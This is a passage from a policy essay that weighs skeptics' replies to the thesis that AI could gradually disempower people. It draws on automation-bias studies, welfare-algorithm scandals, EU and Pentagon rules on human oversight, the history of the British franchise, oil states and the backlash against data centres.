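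Reviewers also miss errors in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the patients received unnecessary drugs.

How well people check an AI's work depends a lot on how hard it is to disagree with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI.

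Skeptics can object that many of these experiments test people who have no reason to care. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Those four all had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, and the three of the nine that did the same found much weaker bias. In a randomized trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of an AI's responses contained clinically significant fabrications. Doctors overseeing the AI caught most of them, and doctors and AI together made fewer errors overall.

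Human review may get worse as AI gets better, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people miss more of a system's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so 40 get through. A better AI makes only 20 errors, but the reviewer checks its decisions less closely and catches 20% of them, so 16 get through. Fewer errors reach the public, but the reviewer now changes four decisions instead of 160. A rule designed only to reduce errors may therefore do nothing to preserve human influence.

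### Doctors and insurers

The skeptic's premise holds up well in patient care. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Most AI devices it has authorized since then, however, only advise a clinician, who can ignore the advice and usually remains liable for the treatment.

Doctors do not seem to copy AI output wholesale either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against blind copying, although the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

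Decisions about whether to pay for treatment get much less protection. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, using a program that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. It said they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputed the account and said the program sped up payment for routine care. The program was much simpler and less capable than today's AI, yet licensed doctors signed the refusals.

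Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision and consider the patient's own circumstances. A doctor who signed a refusal after 1.2 seconds would meet the first requirement but probably not the second, and enforcing the second would require somebody to find out how long the doctor had spent. Liability slows delegation only when the organization that delegates bears the cost of the mistakes. A hospital that misses a tumour may have to pay for it, whereas an insurer saves money when it refuses a claim.

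### Courts and benefit offices

Some American courts use software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. Judges can and do overrule it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky, where judges at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

That is more reassuring about control than about the quality of the decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also describes an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave people pretrial case files with or without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap. Judges have more training and more at stake than the participants did. Still, a reviewer can change a machine's decisions without improving them, and a legislature that wants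 to save money may then ask why it pays for the review.

Benefit offices make far more decisions than courts do, and the people affected can seldom afford a lawyer. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It took their yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and properly claimed benefits while she was out of work in the second. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had earned nothing, and could demand the benefits back.

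Officials used to investigate such discrepancies themselves. The government tried the new method in 2015 and launched it nationally in 2016, leaving recipients to prove that the figures were wrong. The number of notices rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, much faster than doubling every year.

Lawyers inside the government had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal ruled that it was unlawful, but the government did not appeal or stop using the method. It stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

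The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows that harm can occur even when people review the cases. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to flag applications that might be wrong or fraudulent, and the model counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials examined the high-scoring applications, but the system gave them no reason for the scores, according to a 2021 report by Amnesty International. The authority often demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefits, or several years', over small errors. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deeply into debt.

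Judges had the power to stop this but upheld the harsh repayment rule until the country's highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019. The authority stopped using the model in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021.

Skeptics can fairly point out that Australia and the Netherlands both ended the practice, repaid money and held public inquiries. But correction took more than three years in Australia and about seven in the Netherlands, even though the systems were crude and the victims could vote, go to court and see the damage in their bank accounts. A more capable AI that made fewer obvious mistakes would give people less reason to sue.

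### Credit and trading

Some consumer lending is already heavily automated. The American lending platform Upstart reported in 2024 that about nine in ten loans made through it involved no human decision. American law requires a lender to give an applicant specific reasons for a refusal, but does not generally entitle the applicant to have a person reconsider the decision.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation lets people object to significant decisions made solely by machine and ask for human intervention. Lenders might have avoided this by having a clerk approve whatever a credit agency's score recommended. But in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The ruling gives skeptics one of their better replies to the worry that human reviewers will only be reviewers in name, because a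 court can look at whether a human really made the decision.

In share trading, delegation came before regulation. By common estimates, algorithms account for more than half of trading in American shares, and they trade too fast for a person to approve each order. On 6 May 2010 the main American share indices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. The next month, regulators approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. They also made brokers set limits on what their systems could do, but in August 2012 faulty software still lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $460 million in 45 minutes.

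These rules have worked fairly well without requiring people to make individual trades again. Exchanges can halt a market and cancel clearly mistaken trades, and firms can switch an algorithm off. This is close to the looser supervision that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It works partly because trading losses show up within minutes and usually fall on the firm that caused them. By contrast, a lender that unfairly refuses loans to thousands of people may never notice, because it doesn't see which of them would have repaid.

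### Europe's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to require human review by law. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The high-risk list covers credit scoring, access to public benefits, policing and some work of the courts, so these duties would have applied to systems like the Dutch one.

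The Act does not specify how many cases one person may oversee or how often she should be expected to disagree with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists conditions for making her review meaningful. She must know that she may overrule the system, have practice on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see how confident it is when she decides. Overruling it must also not harm her career, as it could if her employer judged her by the number of cases she closed. An employer who bought the system to save staff time has an obvious reason to neglect this last condition.

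The main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that safety law already covers. National Law Review lists medical devices and machinery among these products, and warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause in regulation.

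If AI's share of decisions doubles every three years, it grows by about a third during the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems. If it doubles every year, it grows to about two and a half times its size. Data protection and medical device rules still give Europeans some protection in the meantime. But lawmakers postponed the AI rule after passing it, just before it was due to take effect. A skeptic who expects rules to arrive in time has to allow for delays after a law passes as well as before.

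### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems. Armies also lack most of the checks the skeptic's argument relies on, because a civilian whom a foreign army injures by mistake can rarely sue it, and no outside body licenses weapons as the FDA licenses devices. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the laws of war do apply. They require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, but no treaty specifically covers weapons that choose their own targets.

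American policy on autonomous weapons rests on a 2023 Pentagon directive, which requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, although the operator can override it. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year.

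The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has moved towards delegation. A Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a revision that officials approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The document says that humans now initiate actions, but it anticipates systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It says the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems", but also warns against relying on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

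AI has increased how much each person handles, even with a human in the loop. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven targeting system needed 20 people to match the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

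The skeptics' best evidence in this field comes from the same paper. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the West Point military academy and 702 young members of the public to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice from an AI or a human analyst. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. So training may well help, although the cadets also knew more about AI to begin with. They were also not under fire, and they judged ten aircraft rather than hundreds of targets. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials, which gives an army that trusts its AI a reason to remove humans from the decision.

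Anyone who wants to use a new medical device generally has to show that it is safe. A September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons, not all of which are autonomous, shifts some of the burden onto those who would refuse them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews should take no more than ten days, commanders should weigh the risk of delay, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo doesn't change the rules on using the weapons.

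Suppliers have also tried to limit what armies delegate to AI. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it insisted that its technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. But the June memorandum directs that no company or other outside party should be able, without prior approval, to disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

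International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working out an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had backed a call to negotiate one the month before. But the Geneva talks require consensus among 128 countries, so any one of them can block an agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel among those that opposed moving quickly to binding rules.

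The skeptic's premise is weakest here, because the governments that would have to accept the rule are racing to build the weapons. The US Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and artillery-type weapons by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That year begins in October 2027, when the diplomats in Geneva will be about halfway through their two years.

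## What history shows about institutional adaptation

Rules that arrive late can still work. Britain had factories for about sixty years before it had effective factory inspectors, yet few people would now call the Industrial Revolution a permanent loss of human influence. Skeptics build an argument on this record:

1. Earlier technologies, from the factory to the computer, also put people out of work and made a few others very rich.
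2. Societies responded with labour laws, trade unions, wider suffrage, mass schooling and welfare states.
3. Ordinary people ended up with more money and more political influence than before.
4. Governments now have tools that they lacked in 1800, such as large tax systems and reliable statistics, and most adults can vote.
5. Societies will therefore adapt to AI too, and probably faster.

Institutions have adapted less well to the computer than they did to the factory or electricity. As electricity spread through the United States, high school became normal for teenagers, and in 1935 Congress created Social Security and protected the right to form unions. In the computer age, union membership has fallen from about 20% of American employees in 1983 to about 10%.

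Proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument mostly accept this history, but they ask why employers and governments gave way. If they did so because they needed workers and soldiers, they may not give way again once machines can do the work and the fighting.

### Wages and laws in Britain

Economic historian Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) gives the best-known estimates of what happened to British workers. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the mid-nineteenth, then recovered by 1900.

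The main reforms took even longer. The table counts from 1771, when Richard Arkwright began building his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford.

| Reform | Year | Years since 1771 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory Act that created paid inspectors and limited children's hours | 1833 | 62 |
| Ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills | 1847 | 76 |
| Vote for many working men in towns | 1867 | 96 |
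| National system of elementary schools | 1870 | 99 |
| Secure legal status for trade unions | 1871 | 100 |
| State old-age pensions | 1908 | 137 |
| Vote for all men over 21 and most women over 30 | 1918 | 147 |

Counting from the first mill exaggerates the delay, because few people worked in factories at first. But a girl who started in a mill in 1800, aged eight, would have been 41 when the inspectors arrived and 75 when her grandsons might have got the vote. Some changes also made life harder for the poor. In 1834, two years after the first Reform Act gave the vote to much of the middle class, Parliament cut back poor relief and pushed those who needed it into workhouses.

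Allen attributes the end of the stagnation in wages to investment, not to laws or votes. In his model, the new machines raised the demand for capital, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%. Factory owners invested their profits, and once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, wages grew along with productivity. The timing fits, since wages began to catch up around 1840, when most working men couldn't vote. The recovery is a weak precedent for AI because more machinery made British workers more valuable, as somebody had to operate it. In Restrepo's model, more compute does the same work as people, and the labour share keeps falling.

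Another economic historian, Nicholas Crafts (2020), used newer data in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* and found a much smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16% and real wages by about 12%. Profits grew from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners, and labour's share changed little. Crafts concludes that economists must look elsewhere for an example of rapid technological change seriously reducing labour's share. If he is right, workers fared better during the Industrial Revolution than Allen thought, but we can also learn less from it about how a society would cope with a large fall in labour's share.

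### Why the rich gave up their monopoly on voting

After the 1832 Reform Act, 813,000 people in Britain could vote and about 23 million couldn't. The 1867 Act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and the 1884 Act doubled it. These reforms are puzzling because existing voters could expect the new ones to tax them.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elite extended the vote because it feared revolution. The elite could have bought off the poor with money, but the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the danger had passed. The vote was a more believable promise because it let the poor set taxes themselves.

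Some invented figures show how their model works. Suppose that workers live on 10 a year and the rich could raise this to 15 through taxes. A revolution would give workers 12 a year, because the fighting would destroy some of the wealth they hoped to seize. If workers value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, an income of 12 a year forever is worth 120 to them today. The vote is worth 150, since they would choose the full 15 every year. If the elite keeps power, however, it pays only in years when revolution threatens. Let *q* be the chance of a threat in any later year. The elite's offer is then worth

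15 + 9 × (10 + 5*q*) = 105 + 45*q*

where 9 is the combined weight of all later years. Workers prefer this to revolution only if *q* is more than a third. If threats are rarer than that, only the vote will prevent a revolution.

Oddly, this means workers who can often threaten the elite may get money instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Germany's rulers introduced a welfare state in the nineteenth century but kept real power until the collapse of 1918.

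British politicians did talk about revolution. Earl Grey, who introduced the first reform bill in 1831, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Machine-breaking, the killing of protesters at Peterloo in 1819 and riots by farm workers in 1830 had preceded his bill, and riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the 1867 Act. But Grey had to persuade a Parliament full of landowners, so he had good reason to present reform as a way of protecting them, whatever his own motives.

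Acemoglu and Robinson consider three rival explanations:

- *Values changed.* The Enlightenment may have convinced the elite that excluding most people was unjust. Acemoglu and Robinson object that its ideas were well known across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Sweden and Germany democratized much later than Britain and France.
- *Parties wanted votes.* The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli may have backed the 1867 Act to win over the new voters. But he lost the next election, and the Act increased the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where his party was strongest.
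- *The middle class wanted allies.* It might have expected poorer voters to help it tax the rich. In Britain, however, most middle-class politicians feared that the poor would tax them too.

They accept that all three probably played a part, but think changing values best explain why British women won the vote in 1918 and 1928. Suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they never threatened a revolution. This is the skeptic's best example from the history of the vote, because millions of people gained influence that nobody was forced to give them. The example is imperfect because women's work during the First World War had just shown how much the country needed them.

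If elites extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution, AI could remove that reason. Suppose machines do the policing, so a revolution would probably fail and is worth only 5 a year to workers. Workers who already have 10 a year would do better not to revolt, and the elite would no longer need to offer them money or the vote.

A skeptic can reply that people already have the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take it away, because people become harder to exclude once they have organized parties. But their paper *A Theory of Political Transitions* drops this assumption. In that paper, the elite may stage a coup if democracy becomes too expensive for it, which is more likely in very unequal societies. Rights that people won through past leverage can therefore outlast that leverage for a while, but their survival depends partly on how unequal the society becomes.

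The vote also does not guarantee that people will share the wealth. In Britain, taxes did rise from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the proportion of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. But in later work, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues conclude that democracy's effect on inequality is ambiguous, because democracy can change both taxation and the structure of the economy in different ways.

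### Workers, soldiers and schools

Some British reforms clearly served the needs of employers and the army. When William Forster introduced the 1870 education bill, he argued that the country needed schooling for its industrial prosperity and, now that more men could vote, for the safe working of its political system. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, the army rejected many recruits as physically unfit. The resulting alarm helped bring in school meals in 1906 and medical inspections for schoolchildren in 1907. The 1918 Act gave the vote to millions of men without property, many of whom had just fought in the war.

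Most of these reforms had several causes, so it's hard to tell what would have happened without the need for workers and soldiers. Forster gave two reasons for building schools, and only one of them would disappear if AI did all the work. A government that still answered to voters might want them to be educated even if no employer did. Sweden also shows that a country could extend the vote without first sending its men to war. It stayed neutral in the First World War, and its conservatives accepted the reform in 1918 after an economic crisis, mass protests and revolutions abroad.

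### People protected without labour leverage

Skeptics can also point out that the state protects people even when nobody needs their work. Pensioners, children and disabled people can't win concessions by going on strike, but they still receive money, care and legal rights. Perhaps everyone else could too if their work were no longer needed.

Pensioners are the strongest example of a group that governments support without depending on its labour. When Britain introduced state pensions in 1908, they went to poor people over 70, most of whom had little labour left to withhold. Trade unions and reformers such as the social researcher Charles Booth had campaigned for pensions for about a decade. Workers had their own reasons to help, since they expected to grow old and many were supporting elderly parents. The first pensioners therefore benefited from other people's leverage. Today's pensioners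 have leverage of their own, which comes from their numbers and high turnout rather than from strikes. Since 2011, British governments have promised to raise the state pension every year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%, and they have suspended part of that promise only once.

Children cannot vote and have little ability to organize. Christian reformers such as Lord Ashley fought to limit their work in factories, but so did adult mill workers. The mills needed children to assist the adults, so the workers hoped that shorter hours for children would mean shorter hours for everyone. Later campaigners had less to gain. In 1889, after lobbying by a charity now called the NSPCC, Parliament made cruelty to children a specific crime and let courts remove children from abusive parents. This reform owed more to sympathy than to anyone's bargaining power, although the campaigners were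 influential and the country still needed its children to grow up.

Congressional staff added a ban on discrimination against disabled people to a 1973 US law before most disabled Americans had campaigned for one. The ban covered any programme receiving federal money, but for four years the government delayed the rules needed to enforce it. In April 1977, disabled protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, while a machinists' union and the Black Panthers helped them with transport and food. The government then issued the rules. The protesters had no labour to withhold, but they could embarrass elected politicians, and they had allies who could work, vote and bring supplies.

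The same groups have also suffered where they lacked such protection. Nazi Germany murdered more than 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941, and its propaganda described them as a burden. In August 1941, Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings in a sermon and warned that the same reasoning would be used to justify killing old people and soldiers disabled at the front. Hitler soon ordered a halt to the gassings, probably in part because he wanted to avoid unrest among Catholics during the war. The killings continued more secretly, by starvation and drugs. Even this partial retreat seems to have depended on Hitler's need for other people's cooperation.

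Proponents of the disempowerment thesis can argue that pensioners, children and disabled people had help from relatives, workers and voters whom the state could not ignore. If AI replaced nearly everyone, there might be no such people left to help. A skeptic can reply that a minority needs outside allies because others can outvote it, whereas people without jobs would be most of the electorate and would include the families and friends of those in power. This is a good reply as long as elections decide who governs and officials carry out what voters choose. The pensioners' success is evidence that votes can protect people who don't work, but not that votes would still do so in a state that could run without human workers, officials or soldiers.

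### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues expect states that live on AI profits to neglect their citizens, whose taxes they won't need. Oil states offer a partial test of this prediction. Political scientists call a country that lives on income from abroad, such as oil sales, a rentier state.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to compare each country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the value of its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He adjusted for income, earlier democracy scores, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. On his estimates, being as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports,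 which employ many more people, did not. The result also held outside the Middle East.

Oil did much more harm in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. The country would lose 0.93 points within five years if its average income before the discovery was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

He then looked for reasons for oil's effect on democracy. Governments that collected more of their revenue from taxes on goods, income and profits were more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. So low taxes may explain part of the effect, but most of it has other causes. The effect of taxation on democracy also faded within two or three years. Oil-rich governments spent more on their armed forces, which was associated with slightly less democracy, though the evidence for this link was weak.

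These results give Kulveit and his co-authors only modest support. Ross counted taxes on company profits as ordinary taxes, so by his measure, a state funded by taxes on AI companies would look much like one that taxed its workers. If AI is dangerous for democracy in the way oil is, the danger may come more from generous public spending and well-funded security forces than from the lack of taxpayers.

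Comparisons between countries can also mislead. Saudi Arabia, for example, may be both oil-rich and undemocratic for reasons that long predate drilling there. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and concluded that countries generally did not become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. Ross had already found a hint of this, reporting in a footnote that his oil effect was no longer statistically significant when he adjusted for permanent differences between countries.

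Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data by period. They accept that oil may have done no harm before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the profit. Many governments then seized control of their oil industries, and since about 1980 oil has clearly made transitions to democracy less likely. The political scientist Ranjit Lall used statistical estimates to fill in years of data that were missing for many countries in Haber and Menaldo's dataset, and he also found a harmful effect after governments had taken over the industry.

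The dispute isn't over. *Correcting the Resource Curse* warns that comparisons of today's states can suffer from survivorship bias because they leave out the states that disappeared. If oil helped some small Arabian monarchies stay independent while their poorer neighbours disappeared, such a comparison would make oil look like the cause of monarchy.

If Andersen and Ross are right, what matters is who receives the money. This is a problem for Newman's idea of nationalizing natural resources and paying the proceeds to citizens, because the government would collect the money directly, as oil states have done since the 1970s.

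The Gulf monarchies also fit the proponents' theory badly in one respect. Foreigners make up about 95% of Qatar's workforce, and the country could not function without them, but they have almost no political influence because the state can deport and replace them. Being needed as a group doesn't give workers much leverage if each of them is easy to replace. Qatari citizens, whose work the economy needs far less, receive free healthcare and education and well-paid public jobs. However, they live comfortably without having political control, which is close to what Kulveit and his co-authors call relative disempowerment.

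### Norway

Norway is evidence against the idea that a state stops serving its people once it has a source of money besides taxes. Ross ranked it sixteenth in the world for dependence on oil in 1995, with fuel exports worth about 13% of GDP, yet it is still one of the most democratic countries.

Norway was a democracy long before it found its first large oil field in 1969. It adopted its constitution in 1814 and gave the vote to all men in 1898 and to women in 1913. By the time it found oil, it had competing parties, strong unions and a civil service that voters could trust to manage the money. The government now puts its oil income into a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year.

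Norway is less of an exception to the research on oil than it might seem. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, describes oil as making authoritarian governments last longer, which is different from turning democracies into dictatorships. Most rich countries would already be democracies when advanced AI arrives, so in that respect they resemble Norway more than Saudi Arabia. But already being a democracy does not always prevent entrenchment. Venezuela had held competitive elections for forty years when Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, and he and his successor used oil money and control of the state oil company to entrench themselves. Venezuela was poorer than Norway and had weaker institutions, and oil was not the only cause of its decline.

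Even Norway has never stopped depending on its people. Ordinary taxes and fees pay for roughly three quarters of its budget. Most working-age adults have jobs, conscripts serve in the army, and unions can shut down much of the economy, including the oil platforms. Norway shows that a democracy can receive a great deal of money its citizens didn't work for and still answer to them. It would be a closer precedent for AI if its oil fund paid for almost everything and machines staffed the ministries, the army and the platforms.

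## Public backlash and organized resistance

British workers broke machines, rioted and marched for decades before most of them could vote. Jedlička expects AI to provoke conflict too, and thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment mistakenly leave it out.

### Jedlička's argument

He describes several social processes that could speed up, slow down or redirect the spread of AI:

- *Interpretation.* People respond to what they believe is happening. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Workers may likewise organize against AI because they blame it for layoffs, even if the real cause was bad management.
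- *Mobilization and countermobilization.* People who lose work or autonomy may form a resistance movement. People whose living depends on AI may form an opposing bloc, which he calls "AI-loyalists".
- *Lock-in.* Early decisions can be costly to reverse. British railways still run on the gauge that Parliament chose in 1846.
- *Differences between countries.* Europe's worker protections, China's party control and America's light regulation could make AI spread at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.
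- *Attachment and reactance.* Some people will grow fond of AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI limits their freedom and push back, a response psychologists call reactance.

The "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes so rapid that it transforms society. Jedlička argues that people may react long before any such point. He calls this reaction a "social singularity" if the mere expectation of advanced AI disrupts society enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern it. An ordinary protest or a delayed law would not be enough. Such a disruption could even prevent the technological singularity.

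This is a good objection to the prediction of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict. Attachment and lock-in could deepen people's dependence on AI, and the loyalists could defeat the resistance. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

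For a backlash to prevent gradual disempowerment, four things would have to happen:

1. People notice that they are losing work or influence, and blame AI.
2. They organize.
3. Governments, courts or employers respond.
4. The response reduces delegation to AI and doesn't just move it somewhere else.

### What people object to

Americans distrust AI. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development. In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 congressional elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

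The public is especially hostile to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% of respondents and 52% of Republicans opposed building data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked for reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

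In Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, the head of an AI safety group says data centres represent voters' fear "about being replaced by AI". He may be right, since people who are uneasy about AI may still name water or noise when a pollster asks. But if voters' real concerns are water and bills, a developer could satisfy them by recycling the water and paying for its own power station, and the data centre could still run software that takes over their jobs.

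AI also ranks low among voters' priorities. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue, and a Gallup poll that ranked them tenth out of eleven. This is compatible with the NBC poll, in which 56% called them a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress, because a voter can have many major concerns. A politician can therefore win votes by opposing a data centre, but may not lose many by neglecting the harder question of how far AI should replace people.

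### Blocking data centres

The opposition is well organized. The research project Data Center Watch estimated that local opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data center projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Companies were also building much more by then, so part of the rise may reflect that there were more projects to oppose.

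In November 2026, voters in ten states backed new limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts are slightly higher. Many of the measures ban only data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water, and only another public vote can reverse it. Citizens proposed more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Campaigners claim that the industry and its allies outspent them by about 100 to 1. In Piqua, Ohio, voters also removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta, as WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports.

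Officials have responded, most dramatically in Texas. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited every project's finances, ownership, and use of power and water. Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). In September, Abbott also asked the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits.

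But the pause may not have covered projects outside the main grid or those that generated all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Campaigners found that the agency was still issuing some permits. Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a stricter pause. The agency resumed its reviews on 16 November, weeks before the audit was due, and its first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026). Hinojosa can impose her own pause only after she takes office in January.

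Even where the new limits hold, they may do little to stop people from using AI. Data center projects in Ohio that already have permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, and an Ohio company can use AI that runs there almost as easily as AI that runs in Ohio. Limits on new data centers also let the owners of existing ones charge higher rents.

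A worldwide limit on compute, by contrast, could keep human work valuable in the way Smith describes, but only if it kept tightening. If opponents halved the compute available for AI while better software cut the compute needed for a given task fivefold each year, the remaining computers could do as much work as before after about five months.

### Strikes and workplace rules

Workers have won a few agreements that directly limit delegation to AI. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract they won, AI output doesn't count as written material, so studios can't reduce writers' pay or credit by giving them an AI-generated draft. Studios also can't require writers to use AI.

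Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts closed their ports for three days in October 2024. Their contract, which runs until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. The dockworkers had an advantage over screenwriters because cargo for New York has to land near New York, while a studio can make a film abroad. Both groups won because employers couldn't quickly replace them. Only about a tenth of American workers belong to a union, so few can bargain this way.

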